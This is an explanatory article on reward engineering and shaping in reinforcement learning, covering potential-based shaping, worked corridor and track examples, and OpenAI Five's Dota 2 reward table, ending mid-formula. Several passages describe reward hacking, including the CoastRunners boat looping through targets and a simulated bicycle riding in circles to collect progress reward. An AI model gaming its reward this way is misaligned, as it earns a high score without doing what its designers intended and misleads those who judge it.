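# Reward engineering and shaping in reinforcement learning

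## Rewards, why they are engineered, and how to compare the methods

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called a reward, and it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. It is not given the right output for every example, as it would be in supervised learning. Programs trained this way have beaten professional Go players, and AI companies now use the same approach to make language models follow instructions and reason through mathematics.

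Some tasks, such as video games, come with a ready-made reward in the form of a score. For others, a person has to write a reward formula, collect human judgements from which a second program can learn one, or build a checker that awards points automatically. Reward engineering is the work of choosing the whole reward on which a learner will train. Reward shaping is one technique within it, in which the designer keeps the reward that defines the goal and adds further rewards that guide the learner towards it.

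### A robot vacuum and its dock

A robot vacuum cleaner is in a corridor four floor tiles long, with its charging dock on the fourth tile. The *state* is the robot's situation, here the number of the tile it stands on. Its *actions* are to move left or right, though moving left from tile 1 leaves it against the wall on the same tile. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching the dock and 0 for every other move. Reaching the dock ends the *episode*, which is one complete attempt at the task. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks its next action, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin". In larger problems the policy is usually a neural network. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

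To compare policies one needs a single figure for an episode. That figure is the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones weighted down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight from tile 1 to the dock earns rewards of 0, 0 and 10, for a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A robot that takes two extra moves gets 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. Discounting therefore gives the shorter route a higher return, even though the reward has no term for speed.

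The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Under "always go right", tile 3 has a value of 10, tile 2 a value of 9 and tile 1 a value of 8.1. A *Q-value* is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. On tile 2, the Q-value of going right is 9. Going left leads to tile 1, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. A learner with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

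However, the learner has to estimate those numbers from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, starts with arbitrary estimates (say, all zero). Whenever the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ × (the highest estimated Q-value in s′). Other methods adjust the policy directly. Either way, the rewards are the learner's only evidence about which behaviour is better.

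### How a correct reward can fail to teach

The dock reward is correct, in the sense that the policy with the highest return is the one the owner wants. It is also a *sparse reward*, meaning that it arrives rarely, often only at the end of a task. If the dock is twenty moves down the corridor and the battery lasts exactly twenty moves, a robot that picks directions by coin toss reaches the dock on average once in 2²⁰ attempts, a little over a million. Until it does, every reward and Q-value stays at zero, so the robot has no basis for preferring one action to another, which is known as the problem of exploration.

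The first time the robot reaches the dock by luck, the Q-learning rule above changes only one number, the Q-value of going right from the last tile before the dock. The other nineteen moves were just as necessary but get no credit yet. The robot must then happen to make nineteen correct choices in a row before any credit reaches the second-to-last tile. Some algorithms pass credit back along the whole episode at once, which helps here, but in a longer episode they also credit useless moves. Working out which actions earned a reward is called the credit assignment problem.

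Real tasks have the same structure but far more than two actions. *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) uses chess as its example. The natural reward is the result of the game, so a player learns nothing from it until the game is over. Robots that handle objects have the same problem, because success may register only after the robot has reached for, grasped and placed the object. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists two other defects a reward can have. It can be coarse, giving one score for a long piece of behaviour without showing which parts were good. It can also be a *proxy reward*, a measurable substitute for what the designer wants that may diverge from it.

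Designers therefore engineer rewards for two reasons. Sometimes the right reward is known, but learning from it is hopeless, as in the long corridor. In other cases nobody can write the right reward down. For example, no formula exists for a helpful answer or considerate driving. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that research environments usually come with a defined reward, whereas in many real applications the reward is absent or hard to specify.

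### Shaping, from pigeons to programs

Shaping, the remedy for the first problem, took its name from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had for years used automatic equipment to feed his laboratory animals. In 1943, he and two graduate students tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, by Pryor, describes how he worked the feeder switch by hand instead. He gave food when the pigeon looked at the ball, then when it touched the ball, then when it pecked harder, and very soon the bird was knocking the ball all over its compartment. The pigeon was unlikely to bowl by chance, so a reward only for bowling would have been as useless to it as the dock reward is to the robot.

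The word "shaping" first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals", according to *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001). The article explains how to make a dog hold its head high. The trainer sights a horizontal line on the far wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and moves the line up once the dog does this often. A sceptical journalist from *LOOK* magazine then brought Skinner a Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall. Skinner put horizontal stripes on the wall to measure her jumps, and rewarded higher and higher ones with a camera flash that he had first paired with cubes of beef. The training took twenty minutes, but Peterson suspects from the photographs that Agnes was jumping at the stripes themselves. If so, she had learned to respond to something Skinner intended only as a measuring aid, which is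 an early example of a recurring problem in reward design.

The idea reached robotics in the 1990s. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a computational model of the trainer's procedure and its use on a mobile robot, which learned several tasks starting from the same innate behaviours. Skinner had used one criterion and kept raising it, withdrawing the reward for behaviour that met only the earlier standard. In machine learning, the term took on a slightly different meaning. Wiewiora defines reward shaping as adding rewards for progress to the natural reward, such as a win in a game or a profit in finance, which stays in place throughout. Usage varied, however, and Randløv's *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000) applied the word to altering the task, which is arguably closer to Skinner's method.

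### Four things a designer can change

The *task reward*, R, defines the goal, and people judge the result by it. If a learner makes no progress on R, the designer can add to R, replace it, redistribute it, relabel it, or leave it alone and change the tasks.

Adding means the learner trains on R + F, where F is the *shaping reward*, while the designer still measures success by R alone. In the corridor, F might be a small bonus for each tile gained. This turns a sparse reward into a *dense reward*, one that arrives at many steps. F can also be an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that the learner generates for itself, usually for reaching somewhere new. The best policy for R + F may be a bad policy for R. However, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the best policy stays the same when F is the change in a potential function, which assigns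 a number to each state.

Replacing the reward is more drastic than adding to it, because the learner never trains on R, which may exist only as the designer's intention. The substitute may be a hand-weighted sum of measurable quantities, a formula that a language model has written as code, a *reward model* (a network trained on human or machine judgements to predict the reward), or the output of a *verifier* (a program or model that checks whether a result meets a stated condition). Bahrpeyma points out that the guarantees for added rewards do not apply to replacement. Unless some explicit construction ties the substitute to the original task, whether it preserves the best policy is not well defined.

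A designer can also change which steps or goals earn the existing reward. Redistribution spreads an episode's total reward over its steps, so the robot might receive half a point for each of the twenty moves that took it to the dock instead of ten points at the end. Relabelling changes the goal after the episode. If the robot set out for the dock and ended on tile 13, the learner can treat the episode as a successful attempt to reach tile 13. This works when the policy takes the goal as an input, because practice at reaching tile 13 can then help it learn to reach the dock. Neither method adds a term to the reward, but redistribution can mislead the learner by crediting the wrong steps, and relabelling can do so by giving it practice at the wrong goals.

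The last option leaves R unchanged and gives the learner a *curriculum*, a selection or ordering of training tasks, commonly from easy to hard. If the robot starts one tile from the dock and picks its move by coin toss, it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that move, it starts two tiles away, then three. If it tosses a coin only on tiles it hasn't learned, each stage takes two attempts on average, so learning the whole corridor takes about forty attempts, compared with more than a million for a single success from the far end. This requires knowing where the dock is and being able to start the robot on any tile.

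Bahrpeyma's review has a similar four-way division of its own, which it presents as an analytical device rather than established terminology. It concentrates on signals that change during training. Its last class is broader than curricula and includes any method that leaves the reward alone and adjusts something else, such as how the learner chooses actions. A project may use several of these options at once.

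### Reward hacking and the three measures

Suppose the owner of the vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor and rewards the robot for every gram of dust it picks up. A robot that can empty its own bag could earn points forever by tipping the dust out and sweeping it up again. This is *reward hacking*: earning a high proxy reward without doing what the designer wanted. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and the program learned to score more by looping through three targets than by finishing the race. When a program simply fails to learn, its training reward stays low, but reward hacking looks like success by that measure, so the designer can detect it only by checking performance in some other way.

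No method of supplying rewards is best in general, and three measures make the differences visible.

*Specification effort* is the human work, data and trial runs needed to produce a usable reward. One can measure it in hours of expert time, human judgements collected, or training runs used on earlier versions. O'Reilly's *Rewards*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists the need for deep knowledge of the environment as the first difficulty of reward design. This kind of effort is easy to overlook once the formula is finished.

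*Sample efficiency* is how little experience the learner needs to reach a given performance on the real task. It is measured by counting the steps, episodes or generated tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) needed to reach a fixed level of the task reward. Counting up to a level of the shaped reward would overstate the benefit of shaping, because the added points raise the score even when task performance does not improve.

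*Robustness* is how well a high reward continues to indicate good performance when optimisation is stronger or conditions change. One measures it by training for longer or changing the environment, then comparing the training reward with an independent check, such as human judgement or a test not used in training. Stronger optimisation matters because a proxy can rank mediocre policies correctly and fail only among those with very high reward, which a weak learner never finds, as with the dust-bag trick.

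The measures conflict. The dock reward takes a minute to write and is difficult to hack, but the robot needs a million episodes to learn anything from it. A generous set of bonuses might cut that to a few hundred, but each bonus is one more thing the robot can collect without docking. A careful designer can close those loopholes one at a time, with more effort and more trial runs. There is little theory to shorten the search. Bahrpeyma separates the question of when a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original from the question of when the shaped problem is easier to solve. Researchers have answered the first under stated assumptions. For the second, they have only limited results tied to particular constructions, so designers still largely have to determine sample efficiency by experiment.

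Methods can be compared less precisely across projects than within one. Hours of an engineer's time do not convert exactly into comparisons made by paid raters, and a million steps in a fast simulator may cost less than a thousand on a physical robot. Specification effort is probably the hardest of the three to reconstruct afterwards, since the final formula does not show the versions its designers abandoned.

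## How a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles, and potential-based shaping

Riding a bicycle to a destination requires both staying upright and steering. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to do both on a simulated bicycle. When they added a reward for progress towards the destination, the program learned to ride in circles. A theorem on potential-based shaping, published a year later, explains why.

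### From balancing to steering

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle"), described the balancing stage. At each time step the program received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning. It chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift weight to one side. The only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), is a relative of Q-learning that keeps a fading record of recent actions and shares each reward or penalty among them. This helps because the mistake that causes a fall usually happens some time earlier.

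In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Over 40 learners, the program fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, at which point Randløv stopped the training. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) reports that an earlier reinforcement learner took 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line. Cook is probably describing the same project, and the larger number may include the second, harder stage.

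In that second stage, the goal lay 1,000 metres from the start. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) reports that one neural network kept the balance while another steered. A reward only at the goal would have been as sparse as the robot vacuum's dock reward, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

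A cyclist riding in a circle of radius 20 metres gets 40 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other. If the reward is proportional to the metres gained, with no penalty for metres lost, 25 laps earn as much reward as riding 1,000 metres straight to the goal. The straight ride earns about three times as much per metre, but it ends at the goal and requires steering that the program had not yet learned, while circling earns reward for as long as the bicycle stays up.

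### The boat in the lagoon

A later, similar case is the CoastRunners boat, which looped through three targets instead of finishing its race. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The boat instead circled in an isolated lagoon, hitting the targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

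DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's loop as a case of shaping rewards that were not potential-based: the boat kept the points it earned for hitting a target when it returned to the same place. This explanation of the loop is right, but potential-based shaping alone could not have fixed the game, because the score was the program's entire reward. If OpenAI had cancelled the net reward for going in circles, little would have remained to make the boat finish the race.

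### Four positions and a goal

A track with four positions in a row and a goal just beyond the fourth can reproduce the bicycle's mistake. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and the step into the goal gives 100. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). A rider who goes straight from position 1 to the goal receives −3 + 100 = 97, and a step forward followed by a step back gives −2.

Suppose we now add 3 to the reward for each forward step between positions. A step forward earns 2, a step back still earns −1, and a round trip earns 1. Riding straight to the goal earns 106. Making ten round trips first earns 116, and each additional round trip adds 1 more.

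The alternative is to assign each position a number, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the rider's reward at each step. Suppose the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with a potential of 9 for the goal as well. A step forward still earns the extra 3, but a step back now loses 3 in addition to the usual 1.

| Reward | Step forward | Step back | Round trip | Straight ride from position 1 |
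|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| 3 extra for each step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With potentials, the round trip lowers total reward by 2, as it did before shaping. A potential works like altitude. A walker who returns to the same spot has climbed as much as she has descended, whichever way she went. Every route from position 1 to the goal gains 9 from shaping, so shaping does not change how the routes rank.

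### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this into a general rule in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and let the shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Then R and R + F have the same optimal policies, even if the designer gives high potentials to all the wrong states.

To see why, follow one episode through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards, discounted like any others, add up to

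[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with the third, and so on down the line, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only two terms survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer can make it zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. Either way, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, which the learner cannot change because it does not choose where it starts. Every policy's return moves by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

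The same argument works from any state s after any first action a, which gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the Q-value in the shaped task. Each action available in s loses the same number, so the best action is still the best. The original proof reaches this identity through the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal Q-value as the expected immediate reward plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right, and the result is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. The identity also holds for every fixed policy. A policy that falls 5 points short of the best in the shaped task falls 5 points short in the real one, so a learner that gets close to the optimum has not been misled either.

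### Where episodes end

It is easy to forget to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Suppose a chess program earns 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and its designer uses its lead in material as the potential, with a queen worth 9 pawns. A win with level material gives a return of 1, but a stalemate with an extra queen gives a return of 9, because the game ends before a later step can subtract the 9. If every finished game has a potential of zero, the last move subtracts it, so the stalemate returns 0 and the win still returns 1.

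Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credit this requirement to Grześ (2017). They note that it also applies to the last state of an episode that the training program cuts off after a fixed number of steps. The four-position example seems to break the rule, since its goal has a potential of 9, but this does no harm because there is no discounting and only one way to finish. Subtracting 9 from every potential puts the goal at zero and changes none of the rewards.

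The rule also explains why a constant bonus for every step can change the best policy. Adding c to each reward is the same as giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1), which the designer has to set to zero when the episode ends. If the robot vacuum gets 2 extra points per move and γ = 0.9, docking from tile 3 earns 12 but never docking earns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the best policy is to keep moving without docking.

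### What "necessary" means

The abstract of the 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also describes the potential form as a necessary condition. Any other change to the reward, except the positive linear transformations of utility theory, such as doubling every reward, may produce suboptimal policies unless the designer assumes something further about the task. So for any F that is not potential-based, some task exists in which adding F makes the learner prefer a worse policy.

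Other bonuses can still be harmless in some tasks despite this result. With the bonus of 3 for each forward step and γ set to 0.99, a rider at position 4 can enter the goal for 100, or ride back and forth once first, which is worth −1 + 2γ + 100γ², or about 99. Entering the goal is now better, and heading for it is better from every other position too, so the faulty bonus does no harm. If the prize is cut from 100 to 40, the detour is worth slightly more than 40, so circling is better again. A designer who knows the prize, the discount factor and the layout can check whether a bonus is safe, but one who doesn't know them needs a potential to guarantee it.

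### The best potential is the answer itself

The theorem gives no guidance on choosing a potential, and most potentials are useless. The ideal one is the optimal value function V*, which gives the highest expected return attainable from each state. In the robot vacuum's corridor, with γ = 0.9, V* is 8.1, 9 and 10 on tiles 1, 2 and 3. With these values as potentials, moving right from tile 1 earns 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. Moving right from tile 2 also earns 0, and so does docking, since 10 − 10 = 0. Moving left from tile 2 earns −1.71, and bumping into the wall on tile 1 earns −0.81. Every correct move earns 0 and every mistake is penalized immediately, so the credit assignment problem disappears.

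A designer who knew V* would not need a learner, so in practice the designer has to guess it. Ng, Harada and Russell tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, and each step gave a reward of −1. From most squares, a move towards the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress, so the estimated value of a square d moves from the goal is −d/0.8, or −22.5 when d is 18. They tested this estimate and half of it, a deliberately bad guess. Both sped up learning compared with no shaping, so a potential can help even when it is wrong by a factor of two.

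In a second grid the learner had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. Here the potential was

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. With t = 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The 0.5 is there because the formula ignores the learner's position and assumes that it is halfway to the next flag. This rough version and a more finely tuned one both sped up learning again. The specification effort was small. The designers needed to know the order of the flags and roughly how long the trip takes, and they did not need to know the route.

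### Potentials from a diagram of the task

The flag count is a simple case of what researchers now call a *reward machine*, a diagram of a task's stages showing which events move the task from one stage to the next and what reward each transition gives. It lets a designer make the reward depend on history ("reach the goal, but only after flags 1 to 4") while keeping the problem a Markov decision process, because the current stage becomes part of the state.

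A reward machine also provides a potential with little extra computation. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal with all four flags, and γ = 0.9. We can treat the five stages as a small task in which each transition takes one step. The last stage has a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the first about 0.66. With these values as potentials, a step that completes any of the first four stages receives a shaping reward of 0, and a step that stays in the same stage receives a penalty of a tenth of that stage's value. A computer can solve this five-stage task almost instantly, however large the grid is. But all the squares within a stage have the same potential, so the learner still has to find the next flag by exploring.

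Müller and Kudenko mention that potentials can also come from automatically extracted automata (diagrams of this general kind), formulas in temporal logic (a formal language for conditions such as "A before B") and recorded demonstrations. Other researchers have obtained potentials from vision-language models that score camera images, and from estimates of how promising a half-finished mathematical solution looks.

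### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for Q-learning with a table of values, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Given the same experiences, a learner that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s.

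In the corridor, suppose the first learner starts with all its estimates at 0 and receives shaping rewards computed from potentials of 8.1, 9 and 10, while the second starts with those potentials as its estimates. Both now move left from tile 2. The first receives −1.71 and its estimates are all 0, so its error (the gap between the new evidence and its old estimate) is −1.71. The second receives 0 and reaches a state with a discounted value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, but its old estimate was 9, so its error is also −1.71. Wiewiora proved by induction that the errors match at every update, so the two tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, the learners behave identically, provided they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as almost all methods do.

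When the states fit in a table, a designer can therefore fill in the table directly instead of shaping the reward. With continuous states and a neural network, there are no individual entries to set, so the shaping reward remains a convenient way to supply the same information.

It also shows how a potential can slow learning down. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks whose aim is to reach a goal quickly. If the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because every action the learner tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to one it hasn't tried. A potential raises or lowers the initial estimates, so it can lead to either outcome.

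Even the ideal potential, V*, has this problem. If all the estimates in the corridor start at −20 and the robot updates its estimate fully after each move, a wrong move left from tile 2 gives −1.71 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19.71. That is better than the −20 estimate for the correct move, which it has not tried, so the robot prefers the wrong one. If the estimates start at +20, the correct move gives 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is below the wrong move's estimate of 20, so the robot tries the wrong move next. Müller and Kudenko compared starting estimates on a 25-by-25 grid with V* as the potential. When every estimate started at 1 or −1, learning had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took much longer to settle, and starting slightly below 0 fixed that.

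They then asked whether the designer could repair a mismatch by adjusting the potential, since a neural network's initial estimates are hard to control. Scaling up the potential works poorly. If estimates start at 0 and the only reward is 10 for docking, a potential of 15 on tile 3 gives the docking move a total reward of 10 − 15 = −5, so the robot's first visit to the dock teaches it to stay away. It will eventually unlearn this, as the theorem guarantees, but only after more exploration. In general, the potentials next to the goal must stay below the reward for reaching it, after correcting for the initial estimates.

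Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state works better. With the right constant, ordinary steps towards higher potential raise the learner's estimates and other steps lower them, whatever the initial values were. The drawback comes at the end of the episode, where the terminal potential must stay at zero. If the reward is −1 per step and γ is 0.99, the constant makes every ending look about 100 points better at first, whether the robot has docked or fallen down the stairs. Müller and Kudenko therefore advise caution with short episodes and with tasks where it matters how the episode ends.

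Discounting also distorts the shaping reward when the potential rises smoothly. Suppose the bicycle's potential is the number of metres it has covered out of 1,000, with γ = 0.99. At 500 metres, a step that covers δ metres earns a positive shaping reward only if 0.99 × (500 + δ) exceeds 500, which requires just over 5 metres of progress. A bicycle that covers a few centimetres between decisions therefore gets a negative shaping reward even when it rides straight at the goal. Riding away makes the reward slightly more negative, so the actions are still ranked correctly, but the signal is much weaker than the designer probably imagined.

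### Potentials that change, and advice of any kind

So far the potential has been fixed. A designer may want to update it during training as better estimates of the values come in. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward is

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s),

where t and t + 1 are the times at which the learner arrives in s and s′. The telescoping sum still works, because the number that each step adds for s′ is the same number that the next step subtracts. It would fail if the program looked up both potentials afresh at every step, since any change in Φ between the two would be left over as a free gift or a charge. With a moving potential Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because no single set of starting estimates can reproduce it. Designers have used the time-varying form to make novelty bonuses, which fade as the learner revisits a place, safe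 in the same sense.

Many people find it easier to give advice, such as "go right or down", than to write a potential function that assigns a number to every state. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that converts any such advice into a potential, which is learned while the main learner trains. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found a flaw in this method in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020).

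The method learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), from the advice with its sign reversed. Once this has settled, Φ(s, a) equals minus the advice plus γΦ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action. Rearranged, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice. The shaping reward is therefore the raw advice, and a learner who trains on the task reward plus raw advice can end up with the wrong policy, as the bicycle did. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the potential here depends on the action as well as the state. Subtracting it from the Q-values can change which action has the highest value, so the learner has to add it back before choosing. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that this step was unnecessary if Φ started at zero. However, the discounted sum of shaping rewards leaves behind the potential at the current time, which by then is no longer zero.

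The original experiments tested only good advice, so they did not reveal the change of policy, which shows up when the advice is misleading. On a 20-by-20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, the learner got a bonus for moving right or down, and it learned faster than one without advice. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced that result. Adding the missing correction restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed leaving the reward unchanged and biasing the learner's choice of actions towards the advice at the start, then reducing the bias to zero over time. In their experiments, the learner learned faster with useful advice and still reached the optimal policy when the advice was bad.

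### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem guarantees nothing about learning speed. A misleading potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can keep a learner in the wrong part of the grid for longer than it would have stayed without shaping. Learning the optimal policy in the limit may be of little use for a physical robot that wears out after a thousand falls or a project with a fixed budget.

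Neural networks raise a different difficulty, which is estimation error. Shaping shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking holds even among the limited set of policies that a small network can express. But the network now has to approximate Q − Φ instead of Q. This function may be smoother than Q or much more jagged, and errors in the estimates can change the order of two actions even though the true values keep it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, tests potentials on walking robots and describes the design and tuning of reward functions as often the main challenge in building such systems, so reward design still involves trial and error despite the theorem.

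Modern training programs also handle rewards in ways that the 1999 proof does not cover. Many keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which the learner samples repeatedly. If the stored rewards include shaping from an old potential, the learner mixes steps from several differently shaped tasks, and the terms that should cancel no longer do. Storing only the task reward and recomputing the shaping solves this, but then the correct Q-values change whenever the potential does, and the network has to keep adjusting to them. Bahrpeyma treats replay buffers, value networks that learn from their own estimates, and the rescaling of rewards as conditions under which the guarantee needs checking, and he says it is unresolved how the speed of such changes relates to the learner's stability.

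Programs often clip rewards to keep learning stable, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. This routine setting can change the behavior that the rewards encourage. In the four-position example with potentials, a step forward earned 2 and a step back earned −4, so a round trip totaled −2. After clipping, the steps earn 1 and −1, the round trip totals 0, and the rider has no reason to hurry to the goal.

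## The hand-weighted reward behind OpenAI Five in Dota 2

Few large projects use pure potential-based shaping. According to *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022), most practitioners design their rewards by judgement and accept that the added terms may change the best policy. OpenAI Five, a program trained to play the video game Dota 2, is an unusually well-documented example because *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) includes the full table of rewards.

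### Twenty thousand decisions and one result

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a structure in the enemy base. Towers and barracks stand in the way. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base throughout the game. Heroes gain gold and experience by killing creeps and each other, and spend the gold on items that make them stronger. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

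A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times a second, or roughly 20,000 times per hero per game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. At a typical step, a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions.

The obvious reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This reward is sparse, but unlike the robot vacuum's dock reward, it always gave the learner some signal, because OpenAI Five learned mainly by playing against itself and every finished game had a winner. Credit assignment is difficult because one result has to account for 20,000 decisions by each of five heroes, and a clever escape in minute 5 earns nothing if the team loses in minute 45. Averaging out that noise takes an enormous number of games.

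Discounting makes this worse. Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor by its horizon, which is the length of a step in seconds divided by 1 − γ. With a horizon of 180 seconds, which they used in many of their runs, a win 45 minutes away is worth e⁻¹⁵, or about 0.0000003, of its undiscounted value. The prospect of winning would therefore give a hero practically no incentive at the start of the game.

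OpenAI Five trained for ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019. On 13 April 2019 it beat Team OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none, becoming the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esport. Later that month it played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4 percent, counting 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, the matches excluded a few items, and hand-written scripts made some decisions, such as which items to buy.

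### The table

The project's aim was to win, so winning is the task reward. The learner actually trained on about twenty terms, of which these are the most important:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower, from tier one to tier four | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
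| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gained it |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Striking the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | The hero who struck it |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

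The reward table gives −0.6 for killing an enemy hero because the kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which the table rewards separately. Without the penalty, the total reward would be too high. The −0.16 for finishing off a creep serves the same purpose and brings the total for that event down to about 0.4.

OpenAI Five earns two-thirds of the reward for a building as the building loses health, and the last third when it falls. For a barracks, that is 4 points for the damage and 2 for the collapse, so the agent learns something even from an attack that fails. The reward for a hero's health follows a curve that makes the lower half worth more than the upper half. A hero loses about 0.56 points in dropping from full health to half, and about 1.44 in losing the rest. OpenAI chose the curve once and never tuned it.

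OpenAI added the penalty in the last row because, at one stage, the five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane (one of the three paths between the bases) and fight whoever came. This earned them more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI then assigned each hero to a random subset of lanes and penalized it for leaving them. Seven seconds in the wrong lane reduced a hero's reward more than dying did. A later test with and without lane assignments found little benefit, so they may have been unnecessary.

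Team members wrote the reward once, at the start of the project, based on their own familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. They report that their first choice of what to reward "worked fairly well". However, designing it required people who knew which of the game's many events mattered, and Berner and colleagues do not say how many hours it took.

### Opponents, the clock and team-mates

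OpenAI adjusted these raw rewards in three ways before training on them. First, it subtracted the average reward of the five opponents from each hero's reward. If both teams collect the same amount of gold, the rewards for it cancel out. The subtraction also means that one team's loss is the other's gain. When a hero dies, it loses 1 point, which lowers its team's average by 0.2, so each of its five opponents gains 0.2.

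The next adjustment concerns the clock. Heroes become much stronger as the game goes on, and a hero who struggled to kill one creep early on may later kill several with a single blow. Late play would therefore produce most of the reward, and the learner would neglect the opening. To prevent this, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10),

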